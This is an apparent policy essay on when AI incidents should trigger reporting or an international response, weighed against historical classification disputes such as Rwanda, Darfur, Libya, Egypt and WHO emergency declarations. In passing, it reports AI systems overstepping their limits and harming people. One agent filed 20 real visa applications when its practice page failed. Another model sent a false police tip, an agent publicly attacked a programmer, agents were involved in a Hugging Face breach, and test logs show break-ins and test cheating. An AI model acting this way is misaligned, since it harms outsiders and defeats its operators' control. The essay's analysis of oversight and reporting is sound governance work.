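| 1 | Did AI help cause the incident? | Step 2 | Discard |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Step 3 | Discard |
| 3 | Has there been expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, an uncontained theft of dangerous weights, or a loss of developer control? | Escalate | Step 4 |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | Assess the group at step 5 | Assess it alone at step 5 |
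| 5a | Is there harm of a recognized kind? | Step 5b | Step 6 |
| 5b | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Step 6 |
| 6 | Does its spread across borders need an international response? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases | Step 7 |
| 7 | Will irreversible harm in one country affect others? | Escalate | Step 8 |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have been severe and could happen elsewhere? | Alert | Discard |

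Step 3 is the pre-harm trigger. As with the list of four diseases, a single yes leads straight to escalation, and nobody has to estimate the damage.

Step 4 adapts DORA's grouping rule but uses shorter periods. Incidents count as related if they occur within about 30 days and share a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset. The period is 60 days for incidents that involve similar uses or groups of users, and 90 days for the same behavior in different companies' models, because these patterns take longer to notice.

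At step 7, officials estimate *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent). They estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the model or its data, and restoring things like public trust. Early in an incident, they use the highest value the evidence allows. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping the option to act differently later has a value of its own when consequences are uncertain and irreversible.

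The worst-case rule probably makes *D* less useful than it sounds. Nobody can undo a data theft, so almost any leak would start near 1, and the question about other countries would account for most of the difference between leaks.

A more serious problem is that step 3 is worded too broadly. The question about loss of control is whether the developer lacks a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system. Nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, so the flowchart, read literally, would escalate a petty fraud committed with such a model as soon as it reached step 3. The question about weapons has no exception for a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask, or for information already in a library. A government would need to narrow both questions before using them.

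### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten real incidents through the flowchart. Five escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discards.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers spy on several countries using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | 5b |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualized images of real people, including children | Escalate | 6 |
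| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | 6 |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with AI | Escalate | 5b |
| The same campaign plants false stories for AI models to train on | Escalate | 5b |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert | 8 |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
| Police in India disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | 1 |
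| Israel's military reportedly selects targets with AI | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI does not alert police before the British Columbia shooting | Discard | 1 |

The flowchart worked well in the Moltbook case. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens, some for agents with permission to spend money. The company secured the database within hours, and little harm followed. A law triggered only by harm would not have applied, even though other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

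The images from Grok are good evidence for grouping related incidents. Users generated about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations, an international response that no single image would have prompted.

The ricin case is less convincing. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that he had used AI, so the incident stopped at step 1. But the instructions for that step are to keep a case open and look for more evidence when AI's role is unclear and confidence is low. The authors suggest that a "hold for investigation" status might be needed, although their instructions already nearly provide one. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped with the ricin, step 3 would have escalated the case immediately.

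Step 3 did not escalate any of the ten incidents as they happened, so the test provides almost no evidence about the part of the flowchart meant to catch danger before harm. The case for that part depends instead on the argument about who can see what, which is strong.

The results are weak evidence for the rest of the flowchart too. Gomez and colleagues designed it, chose the incidents, rated their severity and judged the outcomes. They didn't first ask anyone else which incidents deserved an international response, so we can't count the flowchart's misses or false alarms. They picked striking cases and edge cases, but most incidents reported to a regulator would be routine. The two Russian cases also overlap, because one is part of the other.

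Some of the paper's ratings look unstable. It rates the psychological harm at level 4 of 5 in one place and below level 4 in another. It excludes the military case as out of scope, although the flowchart doesn't exclude any domain. It also assumes that the developer of the agent that attacked a programmer could still intervene, even though nobody had identified the model. If the model had been downloadable, step 3 would have turned the alert into an escalation. Officials in different countries, working quickly, would surely be less consistent than the paper.

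The Hugging Face breach is a fairer test of the flowchart because it happened three months after the paper. Once OpenAI had stopped its agents, the flowchart would probably have led to an alert at step 8, since other developers could have the same problem. Before that, it might have led to escalation at step 3. But until 20 July, neither company could have answered the question about loss of control, because nobody had connected the attack Hugging Face could see to OpenAI's agents.

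Gomez and colleagues blame three features of existing rules for missed incidents. Most rules apply only after harm is confirmed, and most consider incidents one at a time. Some also use legal language that nobody can apply quickly. For example, the EU AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident, but an engineer cannot test for that while a model is misbehaving. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance and testing them on real cases. They also recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident, which would have exposed the gap between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

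### Harms that continue all the time

Some harms have no clear starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Milder forms appeared in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. These figures don't show how many of these problems the chatbots caused.

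An ordinary incident trigger works badly for such harms. ChatGPT has users in most countries, so these harms would satisfy step 6 of the flowchart every week, and officials would soon ignore the trigger. If officials excluded them as normal, they wouldn't notice if the harms got worse.

Gomez and colleagues recommend a trigger based on change, like the one banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud and investigates when losses rise above an agreed range. For chatbots, the trigger would be an unusual rise in how common or severe harm is, or a shift in harm toward a vulnerable group such as children.

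With a baseline of 0.07% and a tolerance of 20%, the trigger would be 0.084%, which is about 100,000 more people a week than the baseline. Chance would rarely set it off, because it moves a count of 500,000 by well under 1%. But a change in how the company detects distress could easily cause a false alarm or hide a real increase, so the company would have to run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

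The choice of baseline matters even more. If the company resets the baseline every quarter and the rate rises 5% each time, the trigger never fires, even though the rate is 80% higher after three years. A fixed baseline avoids this. A trigger based only on the rate also doesn't account for growth in the number of users. If that number rises by half and the rate stays the same, another 250,000 people are affected, so regulators would also need a limit on the total number of people affected.

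Each company currently sets its own baseline, in effect. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment" overlap but don't measure the same thing, so nobody can compare the two companies. Gomez and colleagues would standardize the categories first, then require continuous monitoring, and set tolerances last. That order makes sense, but it means a usable trigger is probably years away.

### Near misses and immediate disclosure

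Proposals for earlier reporting multiplied after the Hugging Face breach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends making near misses reportable and covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix what went wrong, with checks that the fixes are made.

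In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defense official in charge of designing a process for doing so. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the incident that prompted this. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete applications there, none of which the department processed.

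A duty to disclose an incident "immediately" can only start when the company notices the incident. In July, another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. Full compliance with such a duty would have shortened the delay only by the days between Anthropic finding out and telling the police. The two months before that depended on how well Anthropic monitored its models.

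On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices containing a definition that could support such a duty. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, calls advanced AI "super intelligence" and defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. An incident can meet this definition without affecting anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

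This definition is much easier to apply than SB 53's. The Hugging Face breach plainly meets it, without any debate about deception or catastrophic risk. The warning signs that an OpenAI team noticed in May probably meet it too.

The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directs. If a terrorist tricks a model into explaining how to build a weapon, that isn't a control incident, because somebody instructed the model. The definition also excludes theft of the model's weights by a person. It therefore covers only one of the three dangers at step 3 of the flowchart, loss of control. A reporting law based on it would need separate triggers for weapons assistance and theft.

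Companies have a reason to resist candid reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report about what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation deals with this by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. GovAI recommends a trial of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. The protection should probably cover the report but not the conduct it describes, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it first.

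### Too many reports

The number of reports an early trigger produces depends heavily on how it defines a reportable event. This matters because the usual objection to early triggers is that they will overwhelm officials with reports of trivial events. Anthropic's review of its test logs found about one break-in at a real organization for every 47,000 logs, so a duty to report break-ins of that kind would produce few reports, while a duty to report every attempt to cheat on a test would produce far more. The federal definition of a near miss lies somewhere between the two, though "reasonably foreseeable" could be read very broadly.

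Grouping reports removes much of the burden. The state would have learned more from one report on the message board that OpenAI's agents used than from a separate report on each agent. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies send a simple notice while they are still dealing with an incident, and a full report later or when officials ask for it. NIS2 already requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

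Short notices are cheap to read. If an official spent two hours on each, a thousand a year would take about one full-time job.

Recognizing which reports matter is harder. A state agency with one reader and no AI specialists might file the warning about the message board with hundreds of reports of harmless oddities. Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of models, so the federal officials best able to recognize a warning could be prevented from seeing it.

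False alarms do more harm when they bring in other governments. Escalation takes up ministers' time and may reveal a weakness to rivals, so the flowchart's milder alert is useful for doubtful cases. It would make sense to use it for some step 3 cases too, such as when a developer suspects but has not confirmed that someone has stolen its weights.

Sorting reports quickly requires a severity scale that all companies apply in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to set up severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but leave the design of a common scale to future work. Until a common scale exists, each company will decide how severe its own reports appear.

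## Whether disputes over classification delay the response

Lower thresholds let officials learn of problems sooner, but they don't prevent disputes over classification. California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53, and the state did not sue until three months later. People who have already decided what they want can use such a dispute as an excuse, so it may not be the cause of a delay even when it appears to be.

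Anyone drafting a trigger needs to know whether disputes over classification cause delay or only give governments an excuse for it. Clearer definitions would shorten delays caused by confusion, but they would help much less when a government doesn't want to act, because it can usually find another excuse.

Past cases offer a rough test of whether a dispute over classification caused a delay or was an excuse for it. If the dispute caused the delay, the record should show that officials had a response ready and used it soon after the dispute ended. If the dispute was an excuse, the record should show that they rejected the response before the dispute began and that settling it changed little.

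### Rwanda and "acts of genocide"

The 1948 Genocide Convention requires its parties to prevent and punish genocide, defined as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, and Hutu extremists began killing the country's Tutsi minority and moderate Hutu. They killed nearly a million people in about 100 days.

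*The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) collects declassified documents that show what American officials knew and said during the genocide. In a discussion paper dated 1 May 1994, Pentagon officials urged caution about using the word "genocide" because a "Genocide finding could commit USG [the US government] to 'do something'".

*By Any Other Name* (Buchwald and Keith, 2019), a study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, reports that State Department lawyers read the duty to prevent genocide as covering only American territory. They advised that a finding of genocide in Rwanda would have no particular legal consequences. On 26 May 1994 a White House legal adviser, Alan Kreczko, gave the same advice in an email quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), but he added that a finding would "increase political pressure to do something about it".

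Officials avoided the word "genocide" even though their lawyers believed that using it would trigger no legal obligation. A State Department lawyer found "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred, and a memo of 16 May proposed saying so plainly. Around 21 May, Secretary of State Warren Christopher authorized officials to say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred. The department later conceded in its guidance that the difference between "acts of genocide" and "genocide" had no legal significance. On 10 June a reporter asked how many acts of genocide it takes to make genocide, and that evening Christopher said he had no hesitation in using the word "genocide".

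Putting decisions about the word beside decisions about the response makes the order of events clearer.

| Date in 1994 | The label | The response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | | Pentagon analysts foresee hundreds of thousands of deaths and expect the US to stay out "until peace is restored" |
| 15 April | | The State Department tells its UN mission to oppose keeping peacekeepers in Rwanda |
| 21 April | | The Security Council withdraws most of the peacekeepers |
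| 1 May | Pentagon officials warn about a genocide finding | |
| 5 May | | The Pentagon rejects jamming the radio stations that direct the killers |
| 17 May | | The Council approves a new force of 5,500 |
| About 21 May | Christopher authorizes "acts of genocide" | |
| 10 June | Christopher accepts "genocide" | |
| 22 June | | The Council approves a French intervention |
| September | | The new force reaches full strength, two months after the killers' defeat |

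The United States had decided to stay out at least two weeks before the discussion paper, for reasons unrelated to the Convention. American soldiers had died on a UN mission in Somalia the previous October, and Congress was reluctant to support another. On 7 June, in remarks the National Security Archive has published, President Clinton explained the limits of American help by listing commitments in Korea, Europe, Bosnia and Haiti.

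A prompt finding alone would not have produced troops. The Council approved the new force before Christopher approved even the weaker phrase. The force still took four months to arrive, a delay in execution caused by governments that were slow to supply soldiers and equipment.

The word "genocide" probably still had some effect. Buchwald and Keith think that pressure to acknowledge genocide helped move Washington from cutting the peacekeeping mission to accepting a larger one. If officials had used the word in April, the withdrawal would have been harder to defend. Avoiding it helped them keep to a decision they had made for other reasons.

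The same officials had earlier been reluctant to use the word "genocide" about Bosnia. In October 1993 Christopher approved the phrase "acts of genocide" to describe Serb atrocities there. He withdrew his approval after Frank McCloskey, the congressman who had been pressing him to use the term, called for his resignation in a newspaper column, which had no bearing on the strength of the evidence.

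### Darfur and the finding that changed little

In 2004, the State Department sent investigators to Chad to interview 1,136 refugees from Darfur, a region in western Sudan where the government and the militias it supported, known as the Janjaweed, were destroying non-Arab villages. On 9 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that genocide had occurred and that the government and the Janjaweed were responsible. He also said that "no new action is dictated by this determination" (Powell 2004, *The Crisis in Darfur*).

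The finding was a close call on the evidence, because the attackers might have meant to drive people out rather than destroy them as a group. The department's legal adviser said, "We can justify it one way, or we can justify it the other." About five months passed between the first internal discussions and Powell's testimony.

The United States was already responding during those five months. It brokered a ceasefire in April, helped set up an African Union monitoring mission, and obtained a Security Council resolution on 30 July that threatened Sudan with further measures. By 2 September it had provided $211 million in aid. Samantha Power, whose book had exposed the evasions over Rwanda, complained that the debate about the word was distracting people from how to save lives. It may have distracted officials, but the dates do not show that they delayed the response until Powell spoke.

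Campaigners expected more action after Powell's finding. "You don't declare genocide and then fail to act," Salih Booker of the group Africa Action told Inter Press Service. The finding helped inspire a large citizens' movement, and Buchwald and Keith link it to Washington's decision the next year not to veto a referral of Darfur to the International Criminal Court. But the finding did not overcome Sudan's resistance or Chinese and Russian support for Sudan.

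A UN inquiry disagreed with Powell in January 2005. It found that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, but it called the crimes no less serious than genocide and recommended sending the case to the court. The Council did so in March. The dispute over genocide therefore did not obstruct the referral, which was one of the strongest measures anyone took.

In other cases too, governments that wanted to act did so without waiting for a formal finding of genocide. When NATO began bombing Serbian forces over Kosovo in March 1999, American officials spoke of "indicators of genocide" but never made a finding. In August 2014 President Obama cited a "potential act of genocide" when he ordered air strikes to protect Yezidis whom the Islamic State had trapped on Mount Sinjar, in northern Iraq. The State Department then took as long as 16 months to make a formal finding.

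### A duty that starts with serious risk

The International Court of Justice later interpreted the Genocide Convention in a way that would have made much of the argument over Rwanda irrelevant. Ruling on Bosnia's suit against Serbia over the atrocities of the 1990s, the court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, "or should normally have learned", of a serious risk that genocide will be committed (International Court of Justice, 2007). The judges wrote that it would be "absurd" to wait until the killing started, because the purpose of the duty is to prevent it.

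This is a duty of conduct, so a state must use the means reasonably available to it. How much it must do depends on its influence over the likely killers, its distance from them and what international law allows. It can't defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded.

The International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica from about 13 July 1995. According to the Court's summary, nobody had conclusively shown that Serbia's leaders knew of the decision to kill the town's men when the forces made it. Serbia was therefore not complicit, because complicity requires full knowledge. The duty to prevent genocide has a lower standard, which requires only awareness of a serious risk. Serbia's leaders could hardly have been unaware of that risk, and they had more influence over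 the Bosnian Serbs than any other government had. They did nothing, so Serbia breached its duty.

By that standard, the United States did not need a finding of genocide in 1994. On 11 April its analysts had predicted a "massive bloodbath", and the remaining question would have been what the country could reasonably do. But the United States rejects this reading of the Convention, and starting a duty earlier won't change how a state acts if it denies having that duty.

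The ruling also has a gap, because a state is liable for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide then happens. A government that ignores a 20% risk of genocide has neglected its duty, but there is an 80% chance that no court will hold it responsible. A government that thinks mainly about liability will therefore give the warning less weight. An AI law could avoid this by penalizing a company for failing to respond to a known risk, whether or not the harm followed.

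Courts are also slow. The Court gave judgment nearly 12 years after the Srebrenica massacre. It had issued an interim order in April 1993 without first deciding whether genocide was taking place. The order required Yugoslavia, of which Serbia was then part, to ensure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. It was in place before the massacre but did not prevent it.

Moving the trigger from the crime to the risk means people no longer have to prove what the killers intended, which is usually the hardest part to establish while the killing is going on. The UN's special adviser on genocide prevention works on a similar principle, under a mandate that covers early warning and rules out deciding whether genocide has occurred. With a trigger based on risk, people can still disagree about which risks are serious.

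### "Hostilities" in Libya and a "coup" in Egypt

Calling the killings in Rwanda genocide could have obliged officials to act. Two American laws can instead oblige officials to stop something they are already doing, which is closer to what an AI company would face under a shutdown law.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into "hostilities" to report to Congress within 48 hours. Unless Congress authorizes the operation or another exception applies, the president must then withdraw them within 60 days. American aircraft and ships began striking Libya on 19 March 2011, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without authorization. The operation continued until the end of October, more than five months past the deadline.

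The administration argued that the clock had never started. In his Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers*, State Department legal adviser Koh (2011) pointed out that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" undefined. Since 1975, government lawyers had taken it to mean active exchanges of fire between American and opposing units. Koh argued that the mission in Libya, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. American forces had moved to a supporting role under NATO on 4 April and had suffered no casualties.

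This was a respectable argument, since earlier presidents had not applied the 60-day rule to heavier fighting in Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, and the leaders of both parties in Congress had accepted that the Libyan operation was lawful. But Goldsmith (2011), in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh*, reported that the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and the Pentagon's general counsel had both told the president that the operation was "hostilities".

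Senator Richard Lugar then pointed out that, according to a 1973 House report, the drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh*, conceded that American forces were engaged in an armed conflict in Libya for the purposes of international law. If "hostilities" is the broader term, it is difficult to see how the operation could be an armed conflict but not hostilities. Koh's best answer was that the House report did not define either term.

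The administration's reading of "hostilities" looks more like an excuse than a mistake. Koh told the senators that leaving the operation early could let Muammar Gaddafi attack civilians again, so the administration had a strong reason to prefer a definition that allowed it to stay. That reason may have been good, but it has no bearing on what "hostilities" means. Congress did not resolve the dispute. JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution* recounts that the House refused both to approve the operation and to cut off its funding.

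On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected a year earlier, and the Obama administration avoided calling it a coup by not saying whether it was one. American spending laws bar most aid to a government after a coup in which the military deposes the elected leader or plays a decisive part. About $1.5 billion a year in aid to Egypt was at stake, including $1.3 billion for its military.

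The army's commander had announced Morsi's removal on television, so nobody needed more evidence. Later that month the State Department said that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that deciding would not be in the national interest. The law specified the consequence of a coup but set no deadline for deciding whether one had taken place.

The administration responded in other ways. It held back four fighter jets in July and canceled a joint military exercise in August, after security forces killed hundreds of protesters in Cairo. In October it suspended deliveries of tanks, missiles and aircraft. It could choose each step and reverse it later, whereas the coup clause would have stopped most of the aid at once. In January 2014 Congress passed a spending law that let aid to Egypt continue, subject to conditions, despite the clause.

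Niger is a milder case. Soldiers overthrew its president on 26 July 2023. The United States paused some aid within days but didn't call it a coup until 10 October, 76 days later. American diplomats spent part of that time trying to restore the president. Delaying the label let them keep it as a threat, so a late classification can be a bargaining tactic as well as a way to avoid acting.

### Declaring a global health emergency

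Disease outbreaks are a better test of whether a label alone can cause delay, because most health officials want to stop the disease. After a country notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) of an outbreak, the WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The International Health Regulations reserve this step for an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through international spread and may require a coordinated response. The WHO's director-general makes the decision after hearing advice from a committee of experts.

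The declaration has little direct legal effect. It allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which countries don't have to follow. It also attracts money and attention, and it may lead other governments to close their borders to the affected country.

The WHO's case counts show how far each outbreak had grown by the main dates.

| Date | Event | Reported cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
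| 23 March 2014 | The WHO publishes Guinea's report of Ebola | 49 | 29 |
| 8 August 2014 | The WHO declares an emergency | 1,711 (to 4 August) | 932 |
| 23 January 2020 | The COVID-19 committee remains divided | 581 | 17 |
| 30 January 2020 | The WHO declares an emergency | 7,818 | 170 |
| 29 February 2020 | A month after the declaration | 85,403 | 2,924 |

Ebola spread for 138 days between the first public notice and the WHO's declaration of an emergency, and reported cases rose 35-fold. In 2015 the Associated Press published internal emails showing that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June 2014. They worried that the affected countries might see it as a hostile act and that it could damage those countries' economies. An outside panel led by Barbara Stocking, which the WHO had appointed to review its work, concluded the same year that the delay was unjustifiable.

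These officials feared that the label would lead others to take steps such as stopping flights, and that they would lose the cooperation of governments whose help they needed. They were not looking for a reason to ignore Ebola, so the label caused at least some of the delay in a way that it did not in Rwanda. The larger international effort followed within weeks, and in September the United States announced that it would deploy up to 3,000 troops.

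It is less certain how much of that effort the declaration caused. Ebola had reached Nigeria in July, two infected Americans had flown home for treatment in early August, and cases were multiplying. Any of these might have led governments to act without a declaration. The WHO could also have sent more staff in June without declaring an emergency.

The emergency label is easier to separate from the response in the case of COVID-19. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. Some members thought it was too early for a declaration, which the committee described as "restrictive and binary" in nature, and the committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later it agreed that the outbreak was an emergency, and the director-general declared one the same day.

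Confirmed cases rose more than 13-fold in that week. Much of the increase came from China testing more people, so it overstates how fast the virus spread. Still, the dispute caused a seven-day delay at a time when a week mattered.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many countries chose to wait and see after the declaration, and it called February 2020 a lost month. The WHO's count of cases outside China rose from 82 on 30 January to 6,009 on 29 February. An earlier declaration might have gained a week, but governments that wasted the four weeks after the declaration might well have wasted the extra week too.

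On 11 March the director-general called COVID-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time. Many governments imposed their strictest measures in the following days, though the word may have had little influence, since Italy's hospitals were already overwhelmed. The January declaration did have legal standing, but it clearly influenced those governments less than the full hospitals did in March.

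### How consistently the committees applied their criteria

*An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) examined 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks to see which of the three criteria each committee had cited and how it explained its advice. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and many statements did not explain which criteria an outbreak had met.

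Published statements are short summaries of private meetings, so the study is stronger evidence that committees explained their decisions poorly than that they reasoned poorly. But if a committee doesn't say which criterion an outbreak failed to meet, outsiders can't tell whether its members doubted the evidence or disliked the consequences.

During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the WHO's emergency committee advised three times against declaring an emergency, even after the disease had crossed into Uganda. In April 2019 it said that a declaration would bring no added benefit. Benefit is not one of the criteria, as Eccleston-Turner and Kamradt-Scott argued that year in *Transparency in IHR emergency committee decision making*. The WHO declared an emergency in July 2019, after more than 2,500 cases. The lack of a declaration had not prevented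 a response, since the WHO had already been fighting the outbreak with vaccines and hundreds of staff for most of a year.

An emergency can still be declared when the advisory committee is divided. In June 2022, the World Health Organization's committee on mpox advised against a declaration when countries had reported about 3,000 cases. A month later there were more than 16,000, and nine members still opposed a declaration while six supported it. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency anyway, and both the vote and his responsibility for the decision were public.

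### The "pandemic emergency" tier

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024 and added a second label, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can apply it to an emergency that comes from a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
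- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and stronger international action involving the whole of government and society

The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the United States rejected them. The words "at high risk" allow the director-general, in principle, to apply the new label before harm occurs, for example before hospitals fill up.

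But the new tier sits above the old one. The COVID-19 committee had asked for an intermediate level of alert, and the Stocking panel had proposed something similar after Ebola, so that the WHO could raise the alarm before declaring a full emergency. Negotiators considered such an "early action alert" but left it out. A committee that hesitates over the first declaration must still choose between an emergency and no emergency, and it must now expect people to ask about a pandemic as well.

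The higher label may also bring heavier consequences. Governments adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under it, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The governments left the details to an annex. Once such terms apply, a company with a scarce vaccine will have a direct financial interest in whether an outbreak is "at high risk" of overwhelming hospitals.

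### Telling a delay from an excuse

The cases divide fairly well when judged by what officials wanted before the dispute and what they did after it.

| Case | Before the label was settled | Afterwards | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Washington had decided to stay out | Little new American action | Excuse |
| Darfur, 2004 | Aid and diplomacy were under way | A referral to the court, but no rescue | Little delay |
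| Libya, 2011 | The president wanted to continue | Never settled | Excuse, with an arguable legal case |
| Egypt, 2013 | The administration wanted to keep most of the aid | Never settled | Excuse |
| Ebola, 2014 | Some WHO staff wanted a declaration | A much larger effort within weeks | Some real delay |
| COVID-19, 2020 | The committee was divided | Many countries waited a month | A week's delay, then a longer one with other causes |

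These cases are famous partly because officials behaved badly or the results were terrible, so they can't show how often each kind of dispute occurs. A dispute that experts settled quickly and sensibly would probably never appear in a book.

The dates on the documents are the most useful evidence about Rwanda. The cable opposing the peacekeepers came before officials worried about the word "genocide", and the legal advice shows they knew that the word created no duty. Most of these documents stayed secret until researchers obtained them years later through freedom-of-information requests, so the public heard officials avoid the word at the time without knowing that they had already decided against the peacekeepers.

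An AI law could require officials to keep a record before they decide whether an incident meets the legal definition. They would write down when they learned of the incident, which part of the definition they doubted, what evidence would settle the doubt, and what they would do if the incident qualified. An official who doubts the evidence should be able to name both the missing fact and the planned response. If officials would do nothing even if the incident qualified, the definition is not what is delaying the response.

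California's statement on the Hugging Face breach gave a result without that information. SB 53 requires only a report, so an account of what the state would have done may have been short. Putting it in writing would still have helped legislators decide whether the law needed a wider definition or stronger powers.

The finding of fact and the legal advice about consequences should be in separate documents. Koh's testimony mixed the meaning of "hostilities" with the harm that leaving Libya would cause. Both subjects deserved an answer, but Congress could have judged each more easily on its own. Parts of the record might reveal a company's security weaknesses and would have to stay confidential for a while, but an inspector or a legislative committee could see them immediately.

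### Heavier consequences and longer disputes

American officials decided within days to use the term "ethnic cleansing" for Kosovo and Darfur, which has no legal definition and carries fewer expectations than "genocide". They took about five months to decide to use "genocide" for Darfur. In 1992 Lawrence Eagleburger, then secretary of state, accused Serb leaders of crimes against humanity, and he apparently decided to do so on the way to the conference where he spoke.

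Part of the difference is legitimate, because genocide requires proof of intent to destroy a group, which is harder to establish than the fact that soldiers burned a village. But US officials avoided the word for weeks in Rwanda when their own lawyers had little doubt, so the difficulty of proof can't explain everything. Buchwald and Keith suggest that Powell found the word easier to use partly because officials had accepted by 2004 the advice that it created no new legal duty. Officials use a label more readily when they expect it to have fewer consequences, and the label did have fewer consequences in Darfur.

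The more a company would lose from a classification, the more it can justify spending to dispute it. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of winning a dispute over whether an event meets the legal definition. If losing means filing a report that costs $10,000, it should spend no more than $1,000 on lawyers. If losing means a shutdown that costs $100 million, it could reasonably spend up to $10 million. With 10,000 times as much money spent on disputing the same few words, lawyers would find ambiguities that nobody had noticed when the definition required only a report.

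A company can benefit from disputing a classification even if it loses. If its model brings in $45 million a day in revenue and the shutdown waits until the dispute is over, a week-long dispute lets it collect another $315 million.

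## How automatic triggers have worked in practice

Supporters of automatic triggers expect them to leave officials fewer excuses for doing nothing. They also expect triggers to shorten disputes with companies that have good reason to stall because they earn money every day the dispute lasts. Since the 1980s, legislators and diplomats have tried automatic triggers for failing banks, nuclear tests, government deficits and epidemics. The results are mixed, mostly because someone still had to make a choice just before or after the automatic step.

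### Closing banks before the money runs out

A bank's capital is roughly what its assets are worth minus what it owes. Losses use up capital first, so depositors are safe while any capital remains. If an insured American bank fails and its assets don't cover its deposits, a federal insurance fund pays the difference.

Before 1991, regulators largely decided for themselves when to take strong action against a weak bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting capital standards. Regulators preferred to work informally with the banks, and in about half the cases their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the cause of the shortage. GAO concluded that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would force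 them to act.

Congress adopted such a system, called prompt corrective action, that December. The table gives the current limits for national banks, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), and the main consequences, from the U.S. Code. The first ratio counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones, and the second treats all assets alike. Two other ratios work the same way.

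| Category | Risk-based capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | No dividend that would make the bank undercapitalized |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Limits on growth, and a recovery plan, usually within 45 days |
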